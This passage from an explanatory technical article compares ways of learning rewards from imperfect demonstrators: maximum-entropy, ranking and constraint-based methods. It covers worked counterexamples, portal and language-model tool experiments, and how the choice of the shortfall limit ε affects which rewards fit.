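Kim and colleagues also construct cases where the first guarantee is arbitrarily strong but other methods still fail. For the maximum-entropy model, they use the earlier example of one good demonstrator and many who always choose the wrong action. If the good demonstrator errs 1% of the time and has ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The poor demonstrators have ε = 1, which excludes nothing, so their number doesn't affect the bound. The proof assumes each β is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover methods like IRLEED that estimate β along with the reward.

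Their example for ranking methods has three actions, of which only the first has any value. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two take the second 95% of the time and the first otherwise, and one always takes the third. The observer learns only that each of the first three demonstrators is better than the fourth. Two of these three comparisons mostly favour the second action, so the T-REX formula gives it all the reward and gives the first action none. The constraint method finds that the first action is best, but it has the advantage of being told that the first demonstrator is optimal. The ranking method is given no comparison between the first action and the second.

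#### Experiments with portals and language models

In the experiments with travellers and portals, the constraint method recovered much better rewards than the maximum-entropy model. The scores are again average shortfalls, so lower is better.

| What each new traveller knows | Maximum entropy, 1 traveller | Maximum entropy, 20 travellers | Constraints, 1 traveller | Constraints, 20 travellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
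| One different portal | 0.564 | 0.550 | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One more portal than the last | 0.594 | 0.330 | 0.428 | 0.002 |

The first row is the more impressive result, because none of those travellers knew more than one portal.

In the language-model experiment with arithmetic tools, the model trained with the constraint method scored the best answer above a slightly flawed one in 70.2% of comparisons on average, compared with 32.3% for the maximum-entropy method. The constraint method's rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five.

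However, this comparison gave the constraint method extra information. Its known bad policy replaced every tool call with a dummy call, and the demonstrators made the same dummy call whenever they didn't know a tool. So the method could learn directly that these calls were mistakes, while the maximum-entropy method had no such example. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the constraints.

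### Choosing the limit

In this approach, ε is hard to find because a demonstrator's exact shortfall depends on the true reward, which the observer is trying to discover. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team that observes professional drivers, test drivers and newcomers. Lap times could show how much slower the newcomers are, but they would not bound the shortfall if the professionals also care about safety or tyre wear. Calibration tasks like those of Ghosal and colleagues could provide an estimate of ε if people fall as far short on those tasks as they do when pursuing their own goals.

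When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose ε and gradually tightening it, while checking performance on validation data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. Checking performance requires an independent measure of success. Kim and colleagues used ε = 0.1 in all their experiments, so the results do not show how sensitive the method is to this choice.

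The three trainees show how much can depend on it.

| ε for every trainee | Possible advantage of the right action in each choice |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | No reward fits |
| 0.111 (exactly 1/9) | 0.33 |
| 0.15 | Between 0.10 and 0.45 |
| 0.20 | Between −0.20 and 0.60 |

At 0.20, the observer can no longer be sure that all three right actions are better than the wrong ones. At 0.10, the limit is too strict, but the observer can tell something is wrong because no reward fits.

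A limit that is too strict can also lead to the wrong reward without the observer noticing. Suppose the first choice matters more than the others, with true differences of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The trainee who gets the first choice wrong has an average loss of 0.167. If the observer still sets ε to 1/9 for everyone, the true reward is no longer feasible, but a reward with a difference of 1/3 for each choice still is. The observer therefore concludes that all three mistakes are equally serious, and nothing in the data contradicts this.
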